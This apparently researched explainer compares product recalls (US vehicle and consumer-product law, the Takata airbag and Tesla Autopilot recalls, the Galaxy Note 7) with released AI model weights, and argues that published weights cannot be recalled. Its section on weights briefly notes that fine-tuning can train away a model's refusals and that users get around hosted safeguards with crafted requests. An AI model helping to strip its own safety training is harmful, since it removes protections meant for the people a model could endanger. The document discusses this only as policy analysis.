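# Why released AI model weights and spread capabilities cannot be recalled

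## What a product recall is and what it assumes

In a product recall, a manufacturer retrieves, repairs or disables goods that its customers already have. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and items of equipment, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). When a carmaker learns that a brake line is faulty, it can identify the cars that contain it and write to their owners, and a mechanic can replace the part.

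The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model may have none of these options. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, and some developers publish the weights as a file that anyone can download. Suppose the developer then discovers that the model gives usable help with building a weapon. It can correct its own copy and publish a better version, but it has no full list of the people who hold the old one, cannot alter the file on their disks, and does not know how many more copies they have made.

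### How a recall works in US law

A vehicle recall starts when either the manufacturer or the Secretary of Transportation decides that a defect is related to safety. NHTSA's regulation *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) then gives the manufacturer five working days to report the defect to the agency. For cars, the report must identify the affected vehicles by make, line, model year and dates of manufacture, and explain how they differ from similar vehicles left out of the recall. A recall therefore covers a limited set of vehicles, which the manufacturer must be able to identify early on.

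The manufacturer must then send owners a first-class letter within 60 days of telling NHTSA about the defect, even if no repair is ready. Under the U.S. Code, the letter goes to each registered owner whose name and address the manufacturer can reasonably find in state records or elsewhere, or failing that, to the last buyer it knows of. In the letter, the manufacturer must describe the defect, evaluate the risk, explain how to get a free remedy and give the earliest date for it.

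The manufacturer chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair and doesn't do it adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or give the refund. The manufacturer owes no free remedy if the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the notice. Under the U.S. Code, it also owes the remedy only "when the vehicle or equipment is presented for remedy", so the owner has to bring the car in. NHTSA cannot make owners do so, and roughly a third of recalled vehicles stay unrepaired.

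The manufacturer keeps a list of owners with each car's identification number and repair status, and every quarter it tells NHTSA how many vehicles dealers have inspected and repaired. It also reports how many it can't reach because they were exported, stolen or scrapped, or because the recall letter never arrived. If too few cars are brought in for repair, the Secretary of Transportation may order a second letter, and after that more letters or a search for the missing owners.

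Household goods aren't registered as vehicles are, and the law on recalling them leaves more to negotiation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees about 15,000 types of product, and its *Recall Handbook* (1999) defines a "recall" as any programme of repair, replacement or refund. The formal name is "corrective action plan", but Commission staff prefer "recall" because the public and the media respond to it more readily. A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that points to a substantial hazard, though it may first take up to ten working days to investigate if it is unsure. Under *15 USC 2064*, the Commission can order a company to notify the public and provide a remedy, but generally only after a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains that the Commission therefore usually tries to negotiate voluntary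 action first. The handbook's goal is to retrieve as many hazardous products as possible "in the most practical, cost-effective manner", which allows for many never being returned.

### Recall and withdrawal

European law distinguishes recalls from withdrawals, although everyday speech does not. Under *Article 3* of the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, a recall is any measure that aims at the return of an AI system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A shop takes part in a withdrawal when it clears toasters from its shelves, but getting them out of people's kitchens takes a recall.

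By the same test, a developer that deletes a model from a download site has withdrawn it. Newspapers may well report that the company "pulled" the model, but that overstates what happened, since people who downloaded the file still have it.

The definitions also fit published weights awkwardly. Both describe a measure by its aim, so a measure can legally count as a recall even if it brings nothing back. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist who runs a model at home is not a deployer. Both definitions also cover AI systems, whereas published weights are a model, which the Act treats as a separate thing that companies can build into many systems. However, another article of the Act does allow the European Commission to order a model's recall.

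### Five conditions

No statute lists the conditions under which a recall can succeed, but the procedure depends on five of them:

1. The maker can identify the items that have the fault.
2. The maker can reach the people who hold those items.
3. The holders cooperate, by bringing the item in or by letting someone repair or disable it.
4. The remedy removes the hazard.
5. The harm done in the meantime is limited, and money can compensate for it.

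Car recalls meet the first condition well, because cars have identification numbers, but they meet the second and third only in part. They are still worth running, because each repair makes one more vehicle safe, whatever the other owners do. The same holds for some faults in AI models. If a model writes insecure computer code, its users suffer the harm, and most of them would presumably welcome a corrected version. But people who want a model for fraud or for making a weapon are the least likely to give it up, so a recall that reached nine in ten holders might remove very little of the danger from deliberate misuse.

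The fourth condition seems easy to meet for a brake line, but it is harder to meet for a product whose danger comes from the same property as its usefulness. The CPSC's handbook discusses one such product, the kitchen knife. A knife has to be sharp to cut food, so its sharpness is not a defect, even though some cooks will cut themselves. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help the software's owner or an attacker, and it is far from obvious that an engineer could remove the second use and keep the first.

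The fifth assumption is that harm happens slowly enough for a recall to work. US vehicle law allows 60 days for the letters and many months for quarterly reports. That pace is acceptable when accidents happen to one car or one household at a time and the injured can sue. For household goods, lawsuits can also alert the regulator to a hazard. A manufacturer must notify the CPSC when three lawsuits over death or grievous injury from the same product end in a settlement or a judgment against it within a set two-year period. That warning would come too late for a hazard that could injure thousands of people at once.

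### Weights, hosted models and derivatives

An AI model uses numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

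A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. It uses "open-weight" instead of the more common "open source" because most such developers publish neither the training code nor the training data, which others would need to reproduce the model. When the report appeared in February 2026, the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading hosted ones on prominent tests of ability.

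Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but altering one costs far less. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small amount of new data, such as text in a language that was scarce in the original data. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. Each method produces a derivative, a new model made from another model's weights. The person who makes it may have no connection to the original developer, and its weights no longer exactly match the original's, which already makes the first of the five conditions harder to meet.

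Fine-tuning can also undo safety work. Developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a user who holds the weights can train that refusal away. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open-weight models under a presidential order, points out that such a user can then distribute the altered model freely. Users of hosted models also get around safeguards, with cleverly worded requests or through fine-tuning services that some developers sell, but the developer can watch for these attempts and respond to them.

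Abilities can also spread without the weights. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to one model and trains a second model on the answers, so that the second acquires some of the first model's abilities. This works even on hosted models, whose weights stay on the owner's servers. Deleting every copy of the first model afterwards would not affect the second.

### Why a copy is not a sale

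A carmaker that sells a car no longer has it, but someone who shares a file keeps the original, and the recipient can share it again in the same way. Each copy takes only a little bandwidth and disk space. The number of cars in a recall stops growing once the factory stops fitting the faulty part, then shrinks as old cars go to scrap. Copies of a model don't wear out, and their number can keep growing after the developer has deleted its own.

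Model weights cannot be returned the way a car can. A driver who hands back a car no longer has it, but someone who deletes the weights on request may have a second copy on a backup drive, and the developer has no way to check.

Some developers release a model in a way that puts the file beyond anyone's control from the first day. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down.

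Some published models are easier to contain than others. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests are more effective. GitHub, a company that hosts software, argued in a comment to the agency that most material on the internet stays obscure unless platforms help people find it. Both points are fair, and they suggest that withdrawing a model can reduce how many people use it. But withdrawal does much less to stop someone who already has the file and a suitable machine.

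### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." They see no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models, can remove a file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers. But a motivated person can still get the model from someone who saved it or uploaded it elsewhere.

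Released models are also hard to repair. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish an update, with no guarantee that anyone will install it. Companies that have built the old version into their products inherit its flaws. NTIA similarly wrote that developers "cannot rescind access to the weights".

For many users, the developer's lack of control over released copies is a large part of the attraction. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company. Speakers of a minority language can adapt a model without waiting for a large developer to take an interest, and no developer can later switch off their copy. Irreversibility protects people who rely on a model but makes mistakes harder to correct, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether a developer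 should publish.

Much of the policy debate is instead about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If an equally capable model is already public, releasing another may add little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the one before, can add up to a large one. NTIA notes that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

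## Takata airbags and household products: how many recalled items get fixed

The largest vehicle recall in US history covers airbags made by Takata, a Japanese parts supplier. Carmakers have worked on it for more than a decade under close federal supervision and still have not repaired every car. Few products are easier to recall than cars, so the Takata figures show roughly how much a recall can achieve when the maker knows which items are faulty and where to start looking for them.

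### The defect

In a crash, an airbag's inflator burns a chemical propellant to make the gas that fills the bag. Takata used ammonium nitrate. According to NHTSA, years of heat, humidity and temperature swings break this propellant down, so that it burns too fast and builds up too much pressure. In extreme cases the inflator explodes and throws pieces of metal at the people in the car, which can happen even in a minor crash.

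NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths from these explosions in the United States, along with reports of at least 400 injuries. Fortune (2022) reported at least 32 deaths worldwide in November 2022, when the US count was 23.

The US recalls cover about 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Press reports sometimes give 67 million as the number of vehicles, which is too high because many cars have two of the recalled airbags. According to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020), the recalls covered about 56 million inflators in 41 million vehicles by December 2019.

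Twenty-eight deaths among 67 million airbags is fewer than one per two million. Most of the airbags will work as intended, so NHTSA tells owners not to disconnect them while they wait for a repair. But the danger is much greater in old cars that have spent years in hot, humid places, and manufacturers have told owners of some of these cars to stop driving them.

Takata pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to a $1 billion settlement, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety* (Canis, 2021), a report for Congress. The company also went through bankruptcy. The recall continued anyway because the carmakers run it and provide the repairs.

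### Too few parts

By November 2014, nine carmakers had fixed about 6% of the almost 8 million cars they had recalled over Takata airbags in the previous two years, according to Bloomberg News calculations in Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Over the next few years the recall grew far faster than suppliers could make new inflators, so NHTSA had to decide who would get them first.

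The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sorted the vehicles into 12 priority groups, mainly by age and climate. Florida, Texas and California were in the hottest and most humid zone, and Maine and Minnesota were in the coolest. In May 2016 the recall covered cars from model year 2011 or earlier in the hot zone, but only 2004 or earlier in the cool one. Manufacturers had to have enough parts for the first group by March 2016 and for the last by September 2020, so the last owners could wait four and a half years longer than the first.

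Some carmakers installed new copies of the same Takata inflator as a temporary fix. The new inflators had the same defect, but they were safer than the old ones because the propellant takes years to break down. NHTSA urged owners to accept the temporary part and return later for a permanent one. A remedy that only postpones the hazard can evidently still be worthwhile, provided the owner returns.

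### Finding the owners

A recall letter has to reach the car's current owner, and many cars with Takata airbags had changed hands several times. Canis describes how manufacturers gathered owners' addresses from several sources and updated them often. They replaced technical explanations with short, urgent ones, wrote in languages other than English where that made sense, and gave dealers incentives to take part. Mechanics also repaired cars at owners' homes and workplaces, and other campaigners went door to door. NHTSA found that manufacturers that combined such methods with letters, texts and phone calls had higher repair rates.

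Some owners never brought their recalled cars in for repair. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Honda recalled a 2002 Accord in 2011 and tried more than 300 times to reach its owner, but the inflator was never replaced, and the car was later in a fatal crash in Kentucky. Warnings against driving have not always worked either. In a *Consumer Alert*, NHTSA described a death in a 2006 Ford Ranger that Ford had already told owners not to drive.

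Canis gives several reasons why owners don't respond. They may leave the letter unopened, struggle to book an appointment, or think the defect too minor to bother with. Others have sold the car. If a dealer has no parts when the letter arrives, a willing owner may lose interest during the wait. A software update avoids some of these problems because the owner doesn't have to visit a dealer, but it can't replace an inflator.

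Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates Takata victims, wrote to officials in 56 states and territories in December 2026 to propose making airbag repairs compulsory. Owners would have to get the Takata repair done before renewing a registration, passing a periodic safety inspection or transferring the car, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026). EconoTimes identified no state that had adopted the plan.

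From 2018 to early 2020, Maryland ran a trial in which it told owners about open recalls when they registered their cars. Canis reports that the trial identified 943,000 open recalls on 456,000 vehicles and that owners had 371,000 of those recalls (about 39%) repaired, though some of those owners would presumably have gone to a dealer anyway. Congress went further with rental companies in 2015, requiring them to repair recalled cars before renting them out.

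### How many Takata airbags remain

NHTSA (2016) reported that carmakers had replaced 11.4 million of the airbags by October 2016, and Axios (2020) put the total at 36 million by January 2020. Twelve carmakers missed NHTSA's December 2017 target for the highest-priority groups, having together repaired 65% of 20 million vehicles, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Wants to Meet with Automakers about Missing Takata Recall Deadline* (2018). But during 2018 the number of unrepaired vehicles in the three most dangerous groups fell by half, NHTSA said.

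By December 2020 the total was about 50 million airbags, and the completion rate was 79%, which is high for old cars. An estimated 11 million vehicles still had a recalled airbag, according to Canis.

The national figure for 2026 is less certain. *Millions Still Driving Vehicles With Deadly Takata Airbags* (2026), an article on the car-shopping site Find the Best Car Price, put it at more than 5 million vehicles in February. The site is not an authoritative source, but the number is plausible. *Decade-Long Recall Effort Leaves Millions of Airbags Unrepaired*, in The Truth About Cars, gives 2024 state counts from Carfax, which tracks vehicle histories: 788,000 unrepaired vehicles in Texas, 739,000 in California, 305,000 in Florida and at least 150,000 in each of eleven other states. The minimum total for those fourteen states is nearly 3.5 million.

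According to NHTSA's February 2026 *Consumer Alert*, FCA, the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles, had replaced more than 6.6 million Takata inflators and had about 225,000 US vehicles left to repair. FCA told the owners of all the unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them.

Honda said in 2024 that it had "replaced or accounted for" more than 95% of its recalled inflators (Claims Journal, 2024). "Accounted for" is a looser standard than repair. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask NHTSA to class an airbag as "dispositioned" if the car's owner has refused the repair or never answered. The car may still be on the road with its original inflator.

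Recalls can also expand to more cars long after those cars were made. In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles, about 1.1 million of them in the United States. According to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026), the inflators in these vehicles contain a drying agent, and all the US deaths involved inflators without one. None of the newly recalled inflators had ruptured, but tests and computer simulations showed early signs that the propellant in some of them could degrade too. Toyota expects to have replacement parts by early 2027.

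### How the regulator calculates a completion rate

NHTSA leaves out vehicles that nobody could repair. Its formula is:

Completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles scrapped, exported, stolen or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Suppose a manufacturer recalls 1,000,000 cars. Dealers repair 600,000, and another 50,000 have been scrapped or exported. The rate excludes those 50,000, so it is 600,000 divided by 950,000, or 63%. NHTSA also counts a car as repaired if a dealer inspected it and found that it needed no work.

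The subtraction is reasonable, since a scrapped car endangers nobody, but it means the rate can rise without any repairs. If the manufacturer in the example deducted another 100,000 cars as unavailable, the rate would rise to 71%. NHTSA acknowledges in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) that it cannot independently verify the deductions or the repair counts that manufacturers report.

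NHTSA compares recalls at the fifth quarterly report after the repair becomes available, a little over a year later. By then, dealers had repaired 60% of vehicles in recalls issued from 2014 to 2018, according to NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021). The 2025 update puts the rate at 61% for recalls issued from 2010 to 2022, ranging from 52% for 2015 recalls to 69% for 2022 recalls. The eventual share is higher because some owners come in later, as many did with Takata.

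The rate falls steeply as cars get older:

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Recalls of 2014–2018 | Recalls of 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 79% | 84% |
| 4–9 years | 62% | 63% |
| 10 years or more | 45% | 34% |

The 2025 update prints the last two figures in the right-hand column in reverse order. That would make the oldest cars more likely to be repaired than middle-aged ones, which contradicts the update's own text and the 2021 report, so the labels are almost certainly swapped. Older cars were also repaired less often within a single model. Among Toyota Camrys recalled in 2013, dealers repaired 88% of the new ones and 37% of those from model year 2003.

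NHTSA suggests that owners of new cars visit dealers anyway for servicing and warranty work, and that dealers still have the first buyer's contact details. Later owners go to dealers less often. The agency doesn't have the data to separate these explanations, or to measure the effect of owners' income and how they view the risk.

Delay also strongly predicts how many recalled cars get fixed. The completion rate was roughly 80% when manufacturers offered a repair within 60 days of reporting the defect, and about 50% when owners had to wait a year. The Takata recalls involved both old cars and late parts, and they pulled down the average for several manufacturers. Subaru's completion rate for its 2015 recalls was 29%, but would have been 85% without the Takata recalls.

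Takata inflators become more dangerous as they age, and their owners also become harder to find and less likely to respond.

### Household products

The CPSC measures its recalls by the correction rate, the share of recalled units that companies have refunded, replaced or repaired. It analyzed 865 cases that it closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016 and found an overall correction rate of 65%, slightly higher than the figure for cars (Williams, 2018, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*).

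But that rate combines products in people's homes with stock that manufacturers, distributors and retailers still held, which is much easier to get back. Suppose a company recalls 100,000 lamps, of which 60,000 are still in warehouses and shops. If it recovers all of those and 5,000 of the 40,000 in people's homes, it can report a correction rate of 65%, although seven in eight of the lamps in homes are still there.

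Data on children's products show a gap of this kind. Kids In Danger is a charity whose founders lost their 16-month-old son in a recalled portable crib. It asked the CPSC for progress reports on 96 children's products recalled in 2022, and 34 of the reports contained enough data to use. In Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024), the average correction rate for those products is 46% across all units, but only 22% for units that consumers had. (Another passage in the same report puts the overall figure at 43%.)

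The 34 products may not be typical. Companies had used a secrecy provision in consumer law to withhold data on 23 others. Those tended to be the biggest recalls and had the most incidents beforehand. One covered 2.2 million baby rockers. By contrast, the charity received 17 months of reports on a toy mirror that had sold 84 units.

An earlier study by CPSC staff, *Recall Notification Technology* (2012), also found that few products came back from homes. It covers 32 recalls of cribs and strollers, with more than 13 million units sold. On average, companies had corrected 15% of the units they had sold. Many of the children had outgrown the products by then, so the staff estimated how many products were still in use, allowing for second-hand ones. Measured against that smaller number, the correction rate was 20%.

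These goods were fairly expensive, averaging $188, and every recall offered a remedy. The companies' main difficulty was not knowing who most of their customers were. They tried to contact about 467,000 people directly, out of the millions who had bought a crib or stroller. The rest had to notice a poster, website or news item, understand that it applied to something they owned, and decide that ordering a repair kit was worth the trouble, with some dropping out at each step.

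CPSC staff cite British research from 2000 in which products costing less than £10 usually had recall rates below 10%, while more expensive ones reached 44% to 51%.

Recalls work better when companies have buyers' contact details, but the improvement can be modest. A US rule that took effect in 1993 required manufacturers to supply a postage-paid registration card with every new child car seat. The share of seats that buyers registered rose from 3% to an average of 27% in the late 1990s, while the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%. A home-shopping retailer that already had its customers' details told the Commission that 60% responded to its recalls. Williams reports that recalls with direct notice to buyers have been the most effective.

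### What the rates leave out

Someone who hears that a cheap toy is dangerous may throw it away. That removes the hazard, but the company has no refund to record, so the toy still counts as uncorrected. Other people put the product away or use it more carefully. The CPSC's staff concluded that their 20% figure probably underestimated what the recalls had achieved.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected to the Commission's reliance on this one measure. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), GAO recommended that the Commission look for other measures to use alongside it, and the Commission supported the recommendation. GAO also found gaps in the data behind the rate. Companies are supposed to report their progress every month, but only 61% had submitted more than three-quarters of their reports.

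Injuries would be a better measure, and some participants at the CPSC's 2017 workshop on recalls suggested tracking incidents as well as returns. Measuring the effect on injuries is harder than counting repairs because it requires estimating how many people would have been hurt without the recall. NHTSA has made similar estimates for safety equipment, and Canis cites its finding that frontal airbags saved about 42,900 lives in the United States up to 2012. But NHTSA's reports on completion rates give only the number of vehicles repaired.

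The Takata death toll does not show how much the repairs helped. Confirmed US deaths rose from 16 in January 2020 to 28 by 2026, while carmakers replaced millions of inflators, but deaths can take years to confirm. Claims Journal reported in September 2024 that NHTSA had just confirmed a death from a 2018 crash in Alabama, after Honda supplied new information. The remaining inflators were also getting older and more likely to explode, so the number of deaths would very probably have been higher without the recall, though it is unclear by how much.

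### What an incomplete recall achieves

Even without an injury count, the case for an incomplete recall is strong when each item is dangerous by itself. If each unrepaired car in the earlier example of a million cars had a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone during the rest of its life, the 600,000 repairs would prevent about 60 deaths. The 350,000 unrepaired cars would still cause about 35 deaths, but they would be no more dangerous than before, and every further repair would reduce the expected number of deaths.

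The completion rate equals the share of danger removed only if all the cars are equally dangerous. Suppose that 20 of every 100 cars are old and five times as risky as the other 80. If dealers repair only the 80 newer cars, the completion rate is 80% but only 44% of the danger is removed, whereas repairing only the 20 old cars removes 56% of the danger with a completion rate of 20%. This is why NHTSA sent scarce inflators to old cars in hot states first, and why the Takata cars still unrepaired, most of them old, deserve more effort than they would if all cars were equally dangerous.

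The calculation also depends on nobody being able to copy an unrepaired car. Because anyone who holds a file can make a thousand copies of it, deleting 80% of the existing copies may leave the file almost as easy to obtain as before.

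## Tesla's Autopilot recall: repair by software update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars, every one it had built with its Autopilot driver-assistance system up to that month. Tesla sent the repair as a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a workshop. By the following spring about nine in ten cars had it. More than two years later, the regulator was still examining whether the update had made the cars safer.

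### The alleged defect

Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to hold the wheel and watch the road throughout. Tesla intended Autosteer mainly for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It examined 956 crashes and, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot being off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after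 the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died in them.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it and did too little to keep them watching the road. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The alleged fault was in how the software monitored drivers, not in a broken part, so new software could plausibly fix it.

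In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla said it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation while "not concurring" with the analysis. But it conceded that in some circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the remedy into five parts. Tesla enlarged the warnings on two models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It tightened the checks on the driver's attention just after Autopilot comes on and when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With that option on, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows enough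 for the driver to notice.

### How an update reaches a car

The details differ between makers, but an over-the-air repair usually goes like this:

1. The maker signs the new software. It uses a secret key to compute a signature that matches only that exact file.
2. The car downloads the file over a mobile network or Wi-Fi. Makers often start with a small group of cars, in case the update itself is faulty.
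3. The car checks the signature against a public key stored in its own computer. If anyone has altered the file, or signed it with a different key, the check fails and the car rejects it.
4. The car installs the new version, often in a spare section of memory so that the old one stays intact. The owner may have to choose a time, since the car can't be driven meanwhile.
5. The car restarts. If the new version doesn't run properly, the car returns to the old one. Once the new version works, some systems block older ones, so that nobody can put the faulty software back.
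6. The car reports its new version number to the maker.

Sending an update to a few devices first matters because a bad update spreads as fast as a good one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Repair by software update requires a connection, so a car that has been offline since 2022 won't have received the fix. The method also requires a device that accepts only the maker's software. An owner who has bypassed that restriction can decline the repair or reverse it, although few drivers would have much reason to.

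Repair by software update also requires the maker to be in business, with its servers running and its signing key safe. On October 3, 2024, the US government opened an investigation into electrical arcing in the JuiceBox, a home charger for electric cars, according to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party copy of the regulator's list. The charger's maker, Enel X Way, had said it would close on October 11. It is unclear whether software could have fixed the arcing, but after a shutdown there may be nobody left to send an update.

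Published model weights meet none of these requirements by default. The file doesn't contact its developer, and any compatible program will run it. A developer can sign a corrected version so that users can confirm it is genuine, but the signature doesn't stop the old version from running.

### How many cars got the update

Tesla began sending the update on or shortly after December 12, 2023, the day it filed the recall, and planned to mail letters to owners on February 10. Many owners therefore had the repair before the letter arrived. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 89.7%, had been repaired by the first quarterly report. The share reached 98.4% in the fifth report, the one NHTSA uses to compare recalls, and 98.8% in the eighth, in January 2026.

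Another Tesla recall had similar results. In 2024 the company recalled about 1.85 million cars for a software update that helps them detect an unlatched hood. Tesla had repaired 98.9% of them by the fifth report and 99.3% by July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026).

Both rates are far above the 61% average for US recalls. They are also above the 84% rate for recalls of cars up to three years old, so the newness of Tesla's cars can't explain the whole difference. Tesla did not raise its rate by deducting cars that nobody could repair, since it reported none as scrapped, exported or stolen. That is hard to believe of two million cars dating back to 2012, and some of the 23,728 cars without the update have very probably been scrapped.

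Two recalls by one company can't show how well over-the-air repairs work in general, and a maker whose cars are older or less reliably connected might do less well. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) gives a 69% completion rate for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, measured 15 months after a remedy became available, but doesn't separate repairs by method. NHTSA officials told GAO they were seeing more recalls that software could fix remotely. GAO said this technology can change the factors that affect whether owners respond and recommended that NHTSA plan regular research on those factors, and NHTSA agreed.

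Delivering the repair by software update was quick, but deciding that a repair was needed took much longer. The investigation lasted 28 months, from August 2021 to December 2023, and the update then reached most of the cars in less than five months. All the fatal crashes that NHTSA counted happened before the recall.

### Whether the update worked

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot and opened another into the recall's software update. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. These fell into the same three groups as before. In nine, the Tesla hit something in front of it, in six it lost traction, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled Autosteer. NHTSA's opening summary, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists no injuries from these crashes.

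Twenty crashes among some 1.8 million updated cars don't prove that the remedy failed, because an update that halved the danger would still leave some crashes. A better test is to compare crashes per mile on Autopilot with and without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage needed to calculate those rates, and for the dates when Tesla sent the update to each car and when the car installed it.

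NHTSA also tested cars before and after the update with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings to the driver began. It found that the single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could switch it off again, even while driving. A car could therefore count as repaired with one of the five parts of the remedy turned off.

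Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new attention checks after releasing them. With a software remedy, unlike a new airbag inflator, the maker can change the repair after the regulator has counted the car as fixed. The change may well be an improvement, but the completion rate doesn't reflect it either way.

RecallCheck still listed the inquiry as open in April 2026, two years after it began. NHTSA had not yet said whether the update was adequate, so the 98.8% figure shows only what share of the cars installed it.

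Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is an even clearer case. Some of its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo reported that it had finished updating every affected vehicle on November 17, 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Yet most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into the remedy. Longer service or better reporting might account for some of the later incidents, but the update did not end them.

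Software repairs done in a workshop can fail in the same way, because how an update is delivered has little to do with whether it works. Ford dealers updated the software for a rear-view camera that could freeze, but five owners complained that it still froze, and NHTSA is now examining that recall too.

Other updates seem to have worked. In July 2026 the regulator closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard to drivers, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported. Tesla had sent out an update in early 2022. There were 300 reports when the inquiry opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026).

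Software can sometimes protect faulty hardware. In some 2023 Teslas, excess voltage could damage a circuit board and cut the power steering. Tesla began sending out an update in October 2023 but didn't announce a recall until February 2025. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 because complaints had fallen markedly after the update, according to 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026).

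### When the maker disables the product

A software update could not have repaired the Samsung Galaxy Note 7, because the fault was in its batteries. Within weeks of the phone's launch in August 2016, some were catching fire. Samsung offered replacement phones with batteries from a different supplier, but some of those caught fire too. In October it stopped making the phone and expanded the US recall to about 1.9 million devices, offering a refund or a different phone to anyone who returned one.

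Some owners liked the phone and kept it, so Samsung used updates to make keeping it less attractive. In September it capped charging at 60% on phones in South Korea, and later extended the cap to other countries. The cap somewhat reduced the strain on the battery and was also a daily nuisance. In December Samsung announced an update that would stop US phones from charging at all. It said owners had by then returned more than 93% of the US phones.

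The mobile network Verizon at first refused to pass on the update, arguing that some customers had no other phone and might be unable to call for help during the holiday travel season. Verizon sent the update in January 2017, the same month Samsung said 96% of the phones had been returned worldwide.

It is hard to say how much the updates contributed. Most of the phones had come back before Samsung disabled the rest, and owners had other reasons to return them, since the phone cost more than $800 and the US government had banned it from flights. Remote disabling probably matters most for the last few percent of owners, who have seen every warning and kept the product anyway. Letters have little effect on these owners, but Samsung could disable their phones because the phones still accepted its software.

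Verizon's objection applies to any product that a maker can switch off while somebody still depends on it.

### Do easy updates encourage unfinished products?

Workshop recalls are expensive, so carmakers have a reason to test their cars thoroughly before selling them. Critics of over-the-air repair argue that cheap updates weaken this incentive, so companies release products early and let customers find the faults.

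Tesla's remote-driving feature, which lets an owner move the car with a phone, fits the complaint fairly well. After releasing it, Tesla had to improve how the cars detected obstacles, camera blockages and moving objects such as gates, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Snow and condensation on the cameras had also caused errors. A company would be expected to plan for gates and snow before launch. Electrek counts six updates, the last in November 2025.

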